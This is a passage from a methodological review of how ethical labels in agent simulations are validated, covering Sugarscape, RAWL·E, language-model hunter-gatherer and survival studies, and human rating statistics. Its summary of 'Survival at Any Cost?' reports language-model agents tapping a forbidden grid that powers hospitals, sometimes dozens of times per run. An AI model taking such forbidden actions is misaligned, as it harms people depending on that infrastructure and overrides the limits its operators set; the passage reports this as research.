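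This argument holds whatever behaviour the ethical reward is for. If the designers had attached it to throwing rubbish at the neighbours, the same theorem would guarantee a weight at which doing so is the agent's best policy. The guarantee is still useful for validation, because if people object to what a verified agent does, and its beliefs were accurate, the fault must be in the specification and not in the code.

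Surveys of machine ethics treat proof as one of several forms of evaluation. In Tolmeijer and colleagues' classification, developers may prove that a system meets a specification, test it, or assess it informally, for example by working through a few scenarios. Of these, only a test against outside judgements, such as those of experts or laypeople, could validate an ethical label. Kremer-Herman, citing a 2012 review, says that earlier agent-based work on ethics failed to evaluate its results fully. Researchers usually evaluate a simulated society by running it and measuring how well it does.

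### A society of utilitarians

Kremer-Herman ran the largest comparison of this kind, using Sugarscape, a simulation that Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell introduced in 1996. Its agents live on a grid where sugar and spice grow. The agents use up both at every step and die if they run out. They can also trade, lend, reproduce, catch diseases, and kill members of other tribes for their resources. By default, each agent goes wherever it can collect the most.

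The paper replaces this default with a version of Jeremy Bentham's "hedonic calculus", his proposal for working out how much pleasure and pain an act will produce. For each possible action, the agent estimates the happiness, h, of everyone the action would affect:

h = c·p·[e(i + d) + γ·e′(i′ + d′)].

Here c is how certain the effect is, and p is how soon it will come. The letters e, i and d stand for the effect's extent, intensity and duration. The primed letters stand for the same quantities in the future, which count half as much because γ is 0.5. In practice, happiness means gains and losses of sugar and spice. The agent adds up the values of h and takes the action with the highest sum.

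Three kinds of agent use this calculus. Utilitarians count everyone equally, egoists count only themselves, and altruists count everyone except themselves. A "selfishness factor", s, covers the cases in between by multiplying the agent's own happiness by s and everyone else's by 1 − s. If a move would add 6 units to an agent's happiness and take 4 from a neighbour's, it scores 6s − 4(1 − s), which is positive only if s is above 0.4. A utilitarian (s = 0.5) would therefore make the move, but an agent with s = 0.3 would not.

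Each society began with 250 agents and ran for 5,000 steps (at least 50 lifetimes) from 500 different starting positions. More than half of the egoist and altruist societies died out, as did more than half of those with the default rule. The utilitarian societies nearly always survived, with a steady population more than three times as large as the others'. One summary in the paper puts their survival advantage at more than double and another puts it at more than triple, so its exact size is unclear. Extending the runs to 50,000 steps barely changed the results.

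Varying s showed that agents other than utilitarians also succeeded. Survival was practically guaranteed for any selfishness between 5 and 85 per cent. Above 90 per cent, deaths rose so sharply that up to a fifth of the population could die in a single step. In mixed societies of egoists and utilitarians, the population ended larger than it began more than half the time once 40 per cent of the agents were utilitarians, and three-quarters of the time at 60 per cent.

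The benefits also held up when attackers had more to gain from violence. In a follow-up, *A Case for Embedding Moral Reasoning in Artificial Agents Engaged in Conflict*, Kremer-Herman and Milkowski raised both the number of tribes, which gives each agent more potential victims, and the loot an attacker could take. They also tried giving greedy agents a basic income of one sugar and one spice per step. The table shows how many societies out of 200 died out.

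| Tribes | Maximum loot | Greedy | Greedy with basic income | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 71 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 103 | 25 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 157 | 117 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 177 | 151 | 0 |

Kremer-Herman and Milkowski conclude that ethical behaviour is necessary in such hostile conditions. They found only that societies of agents following this version of Bentham's calculus survived where societies of greedy agents often did not. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that following the calculus is ethical behaviour.

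Kremer-Herman's 2024 paper assumes that many aspects of ethical behaviour are computable, exactly or to a good approximation. It calls this assumption "bold" and says it does not test it rigorously. It starts with Bentham because his approach is simple, not because he was necessarily right, and acknowledges that sugar and spice capture only a fraction of what he meant by happiness. The results it calls "experimental validation" validate only the claim that cooperative societies outperform selfish and selfless ones in Sugarscape.

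### The circularity argument

Someone might still take the utilitarians' success as a reason to think that the calculus picks out ethical acts. Spelled out, the reasoning would be:

1. The designer labels a certain kind of act ethical.
2. The designer programs or rewards some agents to perform such acts.
3. The designer measures how well each society does, using a measure that such acts tend to raise.
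4. Societies with more of these acts score higher.
5. Therefore, the acts really are ethical.

Steps 2 and 3 would lead us to expect step 4 whether or not the label is right. Step 5 follows from step 4 only if whatever raises the measure is ethical, which is very close to what the designer assumed in step 1. The success is therefore not independent evidence for that assumption. The donate-or-steal model of Hegde and colleagues has a similar problem, since its designers chose the reputation effects that made ethical agents rich.

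The reasoning is most circular when agents are rewarded for improving the same quantity used to evaluate them. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, based their agents on maximin, a principle they take from the philosopher John Rawls, of making the worst-off person as well off as possible. Four agents forage for berries, which they can eat or throw to one another. An agent's well-being is an estimate of how long it could survive on its health and the berries it carries. The agents, called RAWL·E, receive a reward of 0.4 for raising the lowest well-being in the group and a penalty of 0.4 for failing to do so when they could have. A baseline group receives neither.

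The averages below are taken over 2,000 runs in a setting where each agent has its own allotment and some allotments grow more berries than others. The effect size is the difference between the two groups, measured in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Baseline | RAWL·E | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 | 3.09 |
| Inequality of well-being (0 is perfect equality) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.58 |
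| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 | 0.64 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 | 0.27 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 | 0.14 |
| Steps survived, out of 50 | 47.36 | 48.19 | 0.11 |

The largest effect by far is on lowest well-being, which the agents were rewarded for raising. This shows that they learned what they were trained to do. The effects are smaller for outcomes less closely tied to the reward, and the differences in how many berries the worst-off agent and the group ate were not statistically significant. Woodgate and colleagues nevertheless cite higher consumption as a sign of improved social welfare.

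RAWL·E's designers anticipated part of the problem. To "avoid obvious results", they cut the RAWL·E agents' rewards for finding and eating berries from 1.0 to 0.8, so that these agents would not simply receive more reward overall. This makes the comparison fairer, but it is still circular, because the designers judge the agents by the same quantity they reward them for.

Woodgate and colleagues also argue that starting from a philosophical principle, rather than from how agents already behave, helps avoid deriving an "ought" from an "is". They are right that maximin supplies the kind of premise Hume found missing. But the runs start from that premise, so they cannot justify it. A utilitarian who rejects maximin has no reason to reconsider because agents trained to raise the minimum did raise it. The rise in total well-being should interest the utilitarian more, because the agents were not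 directly rewarded for it.

The Sugarscape evaluation is less circular. Kremer-Herman argues, with some justification, that its measures were biased towards greedy agents, if anything, because they count accumulated resources. But population and total wealth are sums over the whole society, and a utilitarian agent similarly chooses its actions by a sum over everyone nearby. Kremer-Herman later calls the results "not surprising at all" for roughly this reason, since the calculus does well at reaching economic success while taking many agents into account.

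Which societies do best also depends on the measure. In the same runs, the utilitarian societies had the lowest average wealth per living agent. Kremer-Herman replies that this average leaves out the dead, and that the survivors in the other societies were rich because so many others had died. That is a good reason to distrust the measure, but it is also a moral argument. It rests on the judgement that the dead should count, which the authors had to bring to the simulation.

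### Labels that the agents can read

Designers can build a label into a simulation of language-model agents by telling the agents about it. In *Why Are We Moral?*, the simulation of prehistoric hunter-gatherers, each agent's instructions assign it one of four moral types. Selfish agents care only about themselves, and kin-focused agents also care about their relatives. Reciprocal agents care about those who show similar concern for others, and universal agents care about everyone. To check that the agents behaved accordingly, the researchers had another language model, GPT-5, infer each agent's type from its actions. Averaged over eight runs, GPT-5 was right 89 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four equally common types.

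The 89 per cent accuracy is mainly evidence that the agents behave as instructed. An agent told to be kin-focused acts in ways a reader can recognise as kin-focused. GPT-5 was identifying which instructions an agent had received, and *Why Are We Moral?* itself describes the behaviour of individual agents as instruction-following. Accuracy fell to 78 per cent when the researchers removed the agents' memory, and to 67 per cent when they reduced the agents to a basic design, which fits this interpretation. These results do not show that the labels match human moral judgement, or which of the four types people would consider most ethical, because GPT-5 did not have to answer those questions.

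*Survival at Any Cost?* gives its agents the label even more directly. Four copies of one language model try to survive for 13 turns, each using a unit of power per turn. They can draw up to 5 units at a time from a shared battery or take 10 from the forbidden grid that powers hospitals and homes. The researchers tested 11 models in 570 runs. Some models almost never drew from the grid, while others did so up to 36 times in a run, even when power was plentiful.

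The study's main ethical measure is the number of times agents tapped the grid, which shows only how often models do something their instructions call wrong. That label is more plausible than most, since most people would surely agree that taking power from hospitals is wrong. Because the instructions both describe the harm and forbid the act, a model that doesn't tap the grid might be responding to either. Researchers could separate the two by running one version that describes the same harm without forbidding anything and another that forbids a harmless act.

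The study's remedy for bad behaviour has the same structure as the RAWL·E reward. Once the "cortisol" or "endorphin" variable crosses a threshold, the program describes the matching feeling, guilt or satisfaction, to the agent in words. This reduced taps by up to 54 per cent and increased cooperation by more than 1,000 per cent. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the agents hardly cooperated without the system.

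In *Survival at Any Cost?*, however, only half of the agents that behaved well by the designers' label also did well by their other measure, survival. By the paper's calculation, all of them could have survived by cooperating. If the design were fully circular, more of them would have survived.

### What a run can reveal

We can learn something about the label from simulation runs, even though the circularity argument shows that success in a simulation does not confirm it. Designers choose the rules for individual agents, and the results can surprise them when hundreds of agents follow those rules for thousands of steps.

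The altruists in Sugarscape follow a rule that sounds admirable, since they consider everyone's happiness except their own. In Kremer-Herman's runs, they starved themselves or walked into the path of attackers whenever this would spare others even a mild inconvenience, and most of their societies died out. An altruist gives its own death zero weight, so any benefit to someone else outweighs it. A philosopher could have worked this out on paper, but the runs made it hard to miss and also showed that even the slightest selfishness prevented much of the harm.

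Agents learned poorly from praise in BridgeWorld, the simulation of islands where agents can drown or starve. In *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, Stenseke (2022) gave the agents adjustable levels of courage, generosity and honesty, and compared several ways of learning these virtues. In one condition, agents learned from the praise and blame of others, who praised rescuing, sharing and telling the truth. In another, they followed a mixed "selfish/selfless" goal. Some agents could also copy the virtues of more successful ones. These are the average death rates over ten repeated experiments with 100 agents each.

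| What the agents learned from | Death rate | Death rate when agents also copied others |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no learning) | 2.45 | not tested |
| Selfish goal | 3.04 | 4.08 |
| Praise and blame | 2.22 | 2.29 |
| Selfish/selfless goal | 1.84 | 1.80 |

The agents that sought praise did only slightly better than those that learned nothing. Stenseke had not quite expected this, and explains it partly by praise encouraging reckless rescues and excessive giving in a dangerous world. Among agents that did not learn, the most self-sacrificing died early and left fewer descendants. This matters for validation because praise is the closest thing in BridgeWorld to moral judgement, even though the programmer decided what the agents would praise. The acts that earned praise were not the ones that kept most agents alive, so labelling acts by praise would give different results from labelling them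 by survival.

Stenseke accepts that judging the agents by death rate might overlook equality, freedom, respect and justice. He also suggests that evaluating some kinds of ethical behaviour requires people. For example, researchers should test whether a machine communicates politely by having it talk to people.

*Why Are We Moral?* did not reward agents for belonging to the more moral types, so the outcome was less predictable. The table shows the number of runs in which each type had living members at the end.

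| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce resources | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Moral types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The kin-focused agents survived most often in the baseline, apparently by accepting help from universal agents and using what they saved to help their own families. When agents could not see one another's types, the universal agents survived in every run because they did not need to work out whom to trust. Each setting had only four or eight runs, so the exact counts mean little, but no type did best in every setting. The designers favoured cooperation to some degree by making hunting dangerous and more effective in groups.

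The paper's discussion says that the findings can support the general proposition that morality is beneficial, but warns against treating the runs in which moral agents fail as evidence that it isn't. It gives two sensible reasons: modern life differs from prehistoric life, and moral agents could choose to cooperate only when it benefits them. But if the first reason is enough to discount those runs, it is also enough to discount the runs in which moral agents succeed, because the simulation is equally unlike our world in both.

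Such discoveries give people something definite to judge. Someone who accepted "considers only the happiness of others" as a definition of ethical behaviour might well reject it after seeing the altruists die to spare their neighbours a small inconvenience. The run would then work as a counterexample does in philosophy, with the advantage that nobody had to think of the case in advance. The simulation only shows what the definition leads to, so a person still has to judge that no ethical agent would behave like that.

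For this purpose, the consequence must come from the definition and not from an incidental setting. Starting Sugarscape from 500 different positions shows that a result does not depend on luck, but all 500 runs share the same rules for combat, disease and reproduction, so varying those rules is a better test. In the follow-up study, basic income looked like a good substitute for ethical behaviour when only 4 of 200 societies died out with it. It looked much worse when a small increase in loot raised that number to 117.

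Runs can also bear on moral questions by testing the factual beliefs behind people's judgements. Someone who approves of a rule because they expect it to prevent misery should care if the rule tends to cause misery instead. A run can show this only if the simulation resembles the real world in the relevant ways, which has to be validated separately. Kremer-Herman says that success in Sugarscape is not truly a measure of success in the real world.

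The utilitarian societies were the most successful in the study by population, lifespan and total wealth, but they had a slightly higher death rate than the others, partly because of how their members decide. The calculation includes the unhappiness of an agent facing death, but the happiness of the others can outweigh it, and then the agent dies for their benefit. In a footnote, Kremer-Herman calls this scenario unsettling and acknowledges it as a key criticism of Bentham's theory. People might well object to such deaths, and running the societies from another 500 starting positions would not show whether they do.

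## People rating the actions that a simulation has labelled

The most direct way to find out whether people would object to a labelled action is to ask them. Their answers help test the label's construct validity, or how well it fits its name. No single number establishes construct validity, so researchers usually look for two patterns. A valid label should agree with other measures of the same concept, in this case people's ethical verdicts, and agree less well with measures of different concepts. Suppose an act's effect on W, the village's total welfare, predicts people's answers to "Was that ethical?" fairly well, but predicts their answers to "Did that make the village better off?" much better. The label is then probably measuring prosperity, and it matches the ethical verdicts only because the two concepts overlap.

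Evidence that a measure is valid in one setting may not carry over to another. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, argue that social scientists still need to validate a computational measure in the study where they use it, even when scores on existing benchmarks are good. The same applies to simulations. If people approve of "donate" in a program where agents only feed the hungry, that is weak evidence that they would approve of it in a program where agents also give to the rich.

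### How a rating study works

To validate the labels in the donate-or-steal model of Hegde and colleagues, researchers would first sample actions from the simulation's records. A random sample shows how well the labels fit typical actions, but it may contain few unusual ones. If one donation in 50 goes from a poor agent to a rich one, a random sample of 100 donations will include about two. Researchers who care about such cases should deliberately include more of them.

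The researchers then describe each action without its label. "Agent 12 donated 20 units" reveals the label, because "donated" implies praise. A better description is "Agent 12 had 140 units and gave 20 to a neighbour who had 30". The program doesn't specify whether the units are food, money or medicine, so the researchers have to choose, and raters will react to that choice even though the formula never used it.

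The raters answer independently and see the actions in random order. The question they answer has to match the label's definition. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) labels the morality of actions in 25 text-based adventure games. It labels an action immoral if any aspect of it is bad, even if something else outweighs that aspect. Breaking a window to rescue a child could therefore be labelled immoral. If researchers asked people whether the act was wrong all things considered, most would say no, but this would not show that the label was mistaken.

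Finally, the researchers compare the labels with the ratings. If they use the majority verdict on each action, a 6–4 split counts the same as a unanimous vote, whereas average ratings preserve the difference.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose the sample contains 100 actions, and the label and the majority of raters classify them as follows.

| | People: ethical | People: not ethical | Total |
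|---|---|---|---|
| Label: ethical | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Label: not ethical | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The label matches people's verdicts on 70 + 15 = 85 actions, so raw agreement is 85 per cent. Much of this could be luck, because most actions are ethical according to both the label and people. If 80 per cent of the actions were labelled ethical at random, the labels would match people's "ethical" verdicts on 0.80 × 0.75 = 60 per cent of all actions, and their "not ethical" verdicts on 0.20 × 0.25 = 5 per cent. Chance agreement is therefore 65 per cent.

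Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most by which it could:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.57.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A program that labelled every action ethical would match people's judgements 75 per cent of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

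Kappa does not distinguish between the two kinds of labelling mistake. Here people reject 10 of the 80 actions labelled ethical (one in eight) and accept 5 of the 20 labelled unethical (one in four). For a finding such as "ethical agents end up richer", researchers should examine the 10 rejected actions. If all of them made the actor rich, the finding might depend on acts that people do not consider ethical.

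### The noise ceiling

No label can match human ratings perfectly if the ratings are themselves inconsistent. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that would recur if researchers took the measurement again, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect consistency. If the random errors in the label and in the ratings are unrelated, then

highest possible correlation = √(reliability of the label × reliability of the ratings).

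This limit is the noise ceiling. The village formula always gives the same result for the same act, so its reliability is 1. If the reliability of people's ratings is 0.64, the ceiling is √(1 × 0.64) = 0.8, and a correlation of 0.72 would be 90 per cent of the maximum. A label that depends on random simulation runs is less consistent. If its reliability were 0.81, the ceiling would be √(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.72, and the same correlation would equal the maximum.

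Researchers can raise the ceiling by averaging more people's ratings. If one person's ratings have a reliability of r, the average of n people's ratings has a reliability of nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). For r = 0.3, averaging ten people's ratings raises the reliability to 0.81 and the ceiling from 0.55 to 0.90.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) investigated how inconsistent people's moral verdicts are by presenting the same choices between kidney patients again in later sessions. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger study with a similar design. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, such as their number of children, the years of life they would gain, and their past violent crimes. Each session had 60 choices, and six of them appeared twice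 in every session.

The 404 people who completed at least three sessions departed from their own usual answer about 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the case. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. A formula that predicted everyone's usual answer perfectly would therefore match about 94 per cent of the actual answers on the most stable case, but only about 80 per cent on the least stable. Ordinary raters may be less consistent, because Keswani and colleagues started with 1,410 people and kept only those who passed the attention checks and came back at least twice, who were probably more careful than most.

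Some of the changes may not have been noise. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants came to rely on fewer features over time, while others changed in ways that looked random. A ceiling calculated from repeated ratings counts both kinds of change as error, which is wrong when a person has changed their verdict after thinking about it. In those cases, researchers have to decide whether the label should match the earlier or the later verdict.

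### Labels checked by annotators

The labels in Jiminy Cricket are unusually thorough. Over six months, a team of students read more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and labelled every morally relevant scenario. Each label records whether the act is good or bad, whether it affects the agent or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Killing a person is a 3, theft is a 2 and lying is a 1.

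As a check, two annotators independently labelled 42 scenarios from three of the games. They agreed on the broad category every time and on the degree 95 per cent of the time. With only 42 scenarios, the true rate of disagreement on the category could still be as high as about 7 per cent. The more serious limitation is that both annotators followed the same guide, so one who thought a particular lie was worse than theft would still have to give it a 1. High agreement therefore shows that people can apply the guide consistently, but people who had never seen it might label the scenarios differently.

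Agreement on single acts, even if perfect, also doesn't show whether the formula that combines them weights them correctly. Jiminy Cricket scores an agent by adding up the degrees of its immoral acts, so one killing counts as much as three lies. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that someone might want to weight murder 100 times more heavily than theft.

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark of 2023 is another set of text-based games with moral labels. It includes formulas for power and harm, and it checks its labels against human annotation. This is closer to the validation that an ethical label in a simulation needs, but here too people can confirm that a scene contains harm without endorsing the formula that turns many such scenes into a score.

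Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, compared labels with human judgements on a larger set of 229 one-sentence descriptions of acts, most of them adapted from published psychology studies. Each act had one label for the moral concern it mainly involved (care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity) and another for its intensity, from −2 for an extreme wrong to +2 for an extreme virtue. Three annotators then labelled all the acts using written guidelines, without seeing the original labels.

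The original label for the type of concern matched the annotators' majority on 198 of the 229 acts, or 86.5 per cent. If the annotators used each of the five categories about as often as the original labels did, chance agreement would be about 21 per cent, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.83. The intensity labels matched the annotators' median on 207 acts, or 90.4 per cent, and only one label was off by more than one level.

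Zhang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.969 for intensity. In this version of kappa, a disagreement of two levels counts four times as much as a disagreement of one level. The high value is good evidence that the labels put the acts in roughly the right order.

The intensity label is the more relevant of the two because its sign separates virtues from wrongs. The agreement is impressive, especially since a language model assigned the original intensity labels. But three people using a shared guide are a small sample of human judgement, and they rated short descriptions of acts rather than events in a simulation.

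### Ethicists, students and viewers

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that derives a rule from human judgements. An ethicist enters a case and says which of two actions is preferable, and the program looks for a general rule that fits every case so far. In one example, an automated car must decide whether to take control from its driver. Both options get scores for how well they satisfy duties such as staying in lane, preventing collisions, respecting the driver's autonomy and preventing harm to people.

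After four cases, the program's rule prefers one option to the other if at least one of these conditions holds:

- it scores at least 1 point higher on staying in lane;
- it scores at least 1 point higher on preventing collisions;
- it scores no more than 1 point lower on staying in lane, no more than 1 lower on autonomy, and no more than 3 lower on preventing harm.

The rule fits all four cases but fails on another of the Andersons' examples. A person is standing in front of the car, and the driver has not begun to brake. Leaving the driver in control scores 2 points higher on autonomy and 2 points lower on preventing harm, with no difference on the other duties. These differences satisfy the rule's last condition, so the rule leaves the driver in control. In the Andersons' example, the car should take over. Entering this case would force the program to correct the rule, as GenEth is designed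 to do. But the failure shows that a rule can match every judgement used to build it and still fail on a new case, so researchers need to test it on cases that were not used to build it.

The Andersons checked their derived principles with an "Ethical Turing Test". The later journal version of *GenEth* explains that the test compares judgements based on the principles with those of ethicists. The Andersons say that their principles passed. They also argue that machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree. That is a sensible precaution for a car, but it removes many of the cases where it would be hardest to match human judgement with a rule.

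Later work did not settle on a standard test. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, describes objective validation as an unresolved problem. Many of the systems surveyed counted as successful if they resolved a dilemma in a particular way, but unless someone asks other people, the designer decides which way is right.

People can also provide the inputs to a simulation without judging its results. In *Elessar*, Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues (2020) surveyed 58 university students about when and with whom they would share their location. They then simulated a society of 580 phone assistants, each with the preferences of one respondent. The assistants decided who could see their users' locations, taking companions' wishes into account.

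Compared with choosing the most popular option, Elessar's method raised the average worst experience in an interaction from −1.154 to −0.568. Fairness, which the researchers defined as the reciprocal of the gap between the best-off and worst-off users, rose from 0.241 to 0.279. The researchers concluded that the assistants "act ethically". The survey made the preferences more realistic, but none of the students judged the assistants' decisions. The researchers could have asked the students whether some of those decisions were fair.

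In *Simulating Ethical Behaviour in Virtual Characters*, Headleand (2016) showed people what simulated agents had done while fleeing danger towards several exits. Egoists headed for the nearest exit and ignored the injured. Altruists went back to help and stood aside to let others through, while utilitarians sometimes helped and sometimes kept going.

In a first experiment, 51 viewers received short definitions of the three behaviours and picked the right one about 65 per cent of the time. Headleand then added "unmotivated" agents, which had no ethical module, and recruited 78 viewers. The table shows which behaviour they thought most likely in each video.

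| Agents in the video | Egoism | Altruism | Utilitarianism | Unmotivated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 48 | 0 | 4 | 26 |
| Altruist | 2 | 44 | 28 | 4 |
| Utilitarian | 4 | 24 | 45 | 5 |
| Unmotivated | 20 | 0 | 10 | 48 |

Across the four videos, viewers chose the right behaviour 185 times out of 312, or 59 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing, which gives a kappa of about 0.46. No viewer mistook the egoist agents for altruists.

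Headleand asked viewers to recognise a behaviour, not to say whether it was right, but some made a moral judgement anyway. For the egoists, 26 viewers chose "unmotivated", which was defined as acting without ethical concerns. One wrote that the agent "just looks out for itself, which isn't ethical". Headleand treats egoism as an ethical theory, so the table counts these answers as errors. At least some of these viewers were probably disagreeing with the label, which makes their answers the most useful in the experiment for validation.

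### Why easy items inflate agreement

Headleand's results look much better if the same answers are scored only on whether viewers could tell agents that help others from agents that don't. If altruists and utilitarians count as one group, and egoists and unmotivated agents as the other, viewers chose the right group 283 times out of 312. Agreement rises from 59 to 91 per cent and kappa from 0.46 to 0.81, but this distinction is easier to make.

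A study of the donate-or-steal model could get a high score in the same way. Nearly everyone prefers donating to stealing, so if the sample contained only plain gifts and plain thefts, people's ratings would agree almost perfectly with the label. They would agree equally well with a formula that would count any act as ethical if it left the actor poorer, including losing money at cards.

Kappa doesn't solve this problem, because it corrects for how often each verdict occurs but not for how obvious the verdicts are. Suppose 80 of 100 actions are easy and 20 are hard, and people call half of each group ethical. A label matches their verdicts on all the easy actions and 10 of the hard ones, and also marks half of each group as ethical. Its raw agreement is 90 per cent and its kappa is 0.8, but on the hard actions alone its agreement is 50 per cent and its kappa is 0. A second label that reversed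 the first one's verdict on every hard action would get the same scores.

The published studies probably benefit from this to some extent. Zhang and colleagues added 80 acts of extreme virtue or extreme wrongdoing to their collection, more than a third of the total. Few people would confuse these with ordinary behaviour. The extreme acts served the study's purpose, but they make overall agreement a poor guide to how well the labels would do on borderline cases.

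### A harder test

A harder test uses cases where plausible formulas give different answers. The invented village again starts with welfare levels of 10 for the nurse, 8 for the farmer, 4 for the child and 6 for the elder. An act is ethical under one formula if it raises total welfare, and under another if it raises the lowest level. If acts are instead labelled by type, giving is ethical and taking is unethical.

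| Act | Raises the total? | Raises the lowest level? | Type label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The farmer takes the child's supper (child −3, farmer +4) | Yes, to 29 | No, falls to 1 | Unethical |
| The nurse takes food from the farmer for the child (farmer −3, child +2) | No, falls to 27 | Yes, to 5 | Unethical |
| The child gives food to the nurse, who hardly needs it (child −2, nurse +1) | No, falls to 27 | No, falls to 2 | Ethical |
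| The child gives food to the hungry farmer (child −1, farmer +3) | Yes, to 30 | No, falls to 3 | Ethical |

Each formula predicts a different pattern of verdicts. If raters approve only of the nurse taking food for the child, their verdicts match the formula about the lowest level. If they approve only of the two gifts, their verdicts match the type label. If they reject all four acts, perhaps because they think a child is too young to give away its food, none of the formulas would fit, and the raters' explanations could show what the formulas leave out.

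Researchers can find such cases by running several formulas on thousands of simulated actions and picking out those where the results differ. Elessar contains one. Frank is in Times Square with his uncle Harold, who does not want his location made public. The score based on total utility favours sharing the location with everyone, while the score based on the largest single loss favours telling only Frank's mother. Elessar's combined score also favours telling only her. To check that result, researchers could ask people which choice they consider right.

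Zhang and colleagues used a similar design with 25 people. Some questions asked participants to compare a person who had done one extremely virtuous thing and one minor wrong with a person who had done two slightly virtuous things. Language models had rated each act separately, and the ratings added up to nearly the same total for both people. A rule that adds acts together would rate the two people about equally, while a rule that gives extra weight to extreme acts would rate the first higher. The participants were divided on these questions. With 25 raters, the margin of error on each question is about 20 percentage points either way, so a real preference could be hard to detect. The totals also came from models' ratings, so the participants may not have considered the two sides equal.

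A better version would use at least 100 raters, which halves the margin of error, and several differently worded cases for each disagreement between formulas. It would include a few easy cases to check raters' attention but leave them out of the main score. The researchers would fix the formulas before collecting any ratings, so that nobody could adjust a formula to fit the ratings. They would also calculate a separate noise ceiling for the hard cases, since Keswani and colleagues found that people are less consistent on these.

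Having raters judge the hard cases again in a later session would also help explain an even split. If many switch sides, they may see little difference between the options, as a formula that scores the options equally would predict. If they keep their opposing answers, they disagree with one another, and no single label can match them all.

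## Experiments on how people judge acts of helping

Disagreement among raters limits how well any label can match them. But a label can also fail when the raters agree with one another, if their verdicts depend on something its formula leaves out. The argument is short:

1. A label gives the same verdict to any two acts that are alike in the variables its formula uses.
2. People judge some of these acts differently.
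3. So the label cannot match people's judgement across those acts.

Step 1 is true of every formula. Suppose a simulation contains 100 vaccinations, each of which raises W, the village's total welfare, by the same amount. People approve of 80 of them and reject 20. Labelling actions by W would mark either all 100 or none as ethical, so the labels can match at most 80 of people's verdicts, whatever threshold the formula uses.

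Step 2 is a claim about people that experiments can test. The ideal experiment would compare people's judgements of two stories that match on all the label's variables and differ in only one other way. Psychologists and health researchers did not design their studies to validate simulations, so some come much closer to this ideal than others.

### What the helper knows and intends

Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, separated three things that usually go together: what a person believes will happen, what they want to happen, and what does happen. In one story, Jenny is welding a piece of metal that her partner is holding. The story's eight versions vary whether she wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she expects the heat to reach it, and whether the partner gets burned or lets go in time. Cushman wrote eight such stories and showed each participant one version of each. One group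 of 160 people rated how wrong the behaviour was, and another 160 rated how much blame the person deserved.

The table shows how much of the variation in average ratings, within each story, each factor explained.

| Factor | Wrongness | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that harm would occur | 62% | 50% |
| Desire for harm | 21% | 13% |
| Whether harm occurred | 3% | 22% |
| Interactions and error | 14% | 15% |

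A label based only on whether harm occurred could explain at most 3 per cent of this variation in wrongness, a correlation of √0.03, or about 0.17. For blame, the limit would be √0.22, or about 0.47. These figures are low partly because, by design, the person was mistaken about the result in half of the versions. In everyday life, people who expect to cause harm usually do, so a label based on outcomes would do better there.

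In an example from Young and Saxe (2011), people generally forgive a hunter who aims at a bird and hits his partner, but condemn one who aimed at the partner. Both cases involve harm, and praise for helping may work somewhat differently. According to a review by Kupfer et al. (2026), *Mental states*, people weigh mental states and outcomes differently depending on whether they are judging wrongness, blame, praise or character. Researchers validating a label therefore need to decide which of these judgements it should match.

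Still, the village label has a problem because it leaves out what the nurse believes and wants. Suppose she wants to poison the child but picks up the vaccine by mistake. W rises exactly as it does when she means to help, so the act counts as ethical under the formula. If Cushman's results carry over, people would call her behaviour very wrong.

A real vaccination campaign raises the same issue. In early 2011, the CIA was trying to confirm that Osama bin Laden lived in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The agency recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination drive in the town, the *Guardian* reported that July. The drive was cover for obtaining DNA from the children in the compound. Health workers began in a poorer district to make it look genuine. The vaccine was real but normally takes three doses. When the second was due, the team moved on to bin Laden's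 suburb instead.

A type label of "provide vaccine" would treat the Abbottabad vaccination drive like any other. A formula that counted only medical benefit would score it the same as a charity's campaign that ran out of money after one dose. But the charity was trying to protect the children, and its patients knew what they were agreeing to. The families in Abbottabad had agreed to a vaccination, not to help an intelligence agency identify their neighbours. The formula leaves out the purpose of the act and the consent of the people it affects.

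Deans of American public health schools protested to President Obama in 2013 about the CIA's use of vaccination programmes as cover, and the White House announced the following year that the agency would stop. The protest is weaker evidence than an experiment would be, because the deans also worried that families would distrust later vaccination campaigns, and a formula that covered a long enough period would count that harm. To isolate the effects of purpose and consent, researchers could tell raters that nobody ever discovered the deception. Any remaining difference between their verdicts on the two campaigns could not then come from lost trust.

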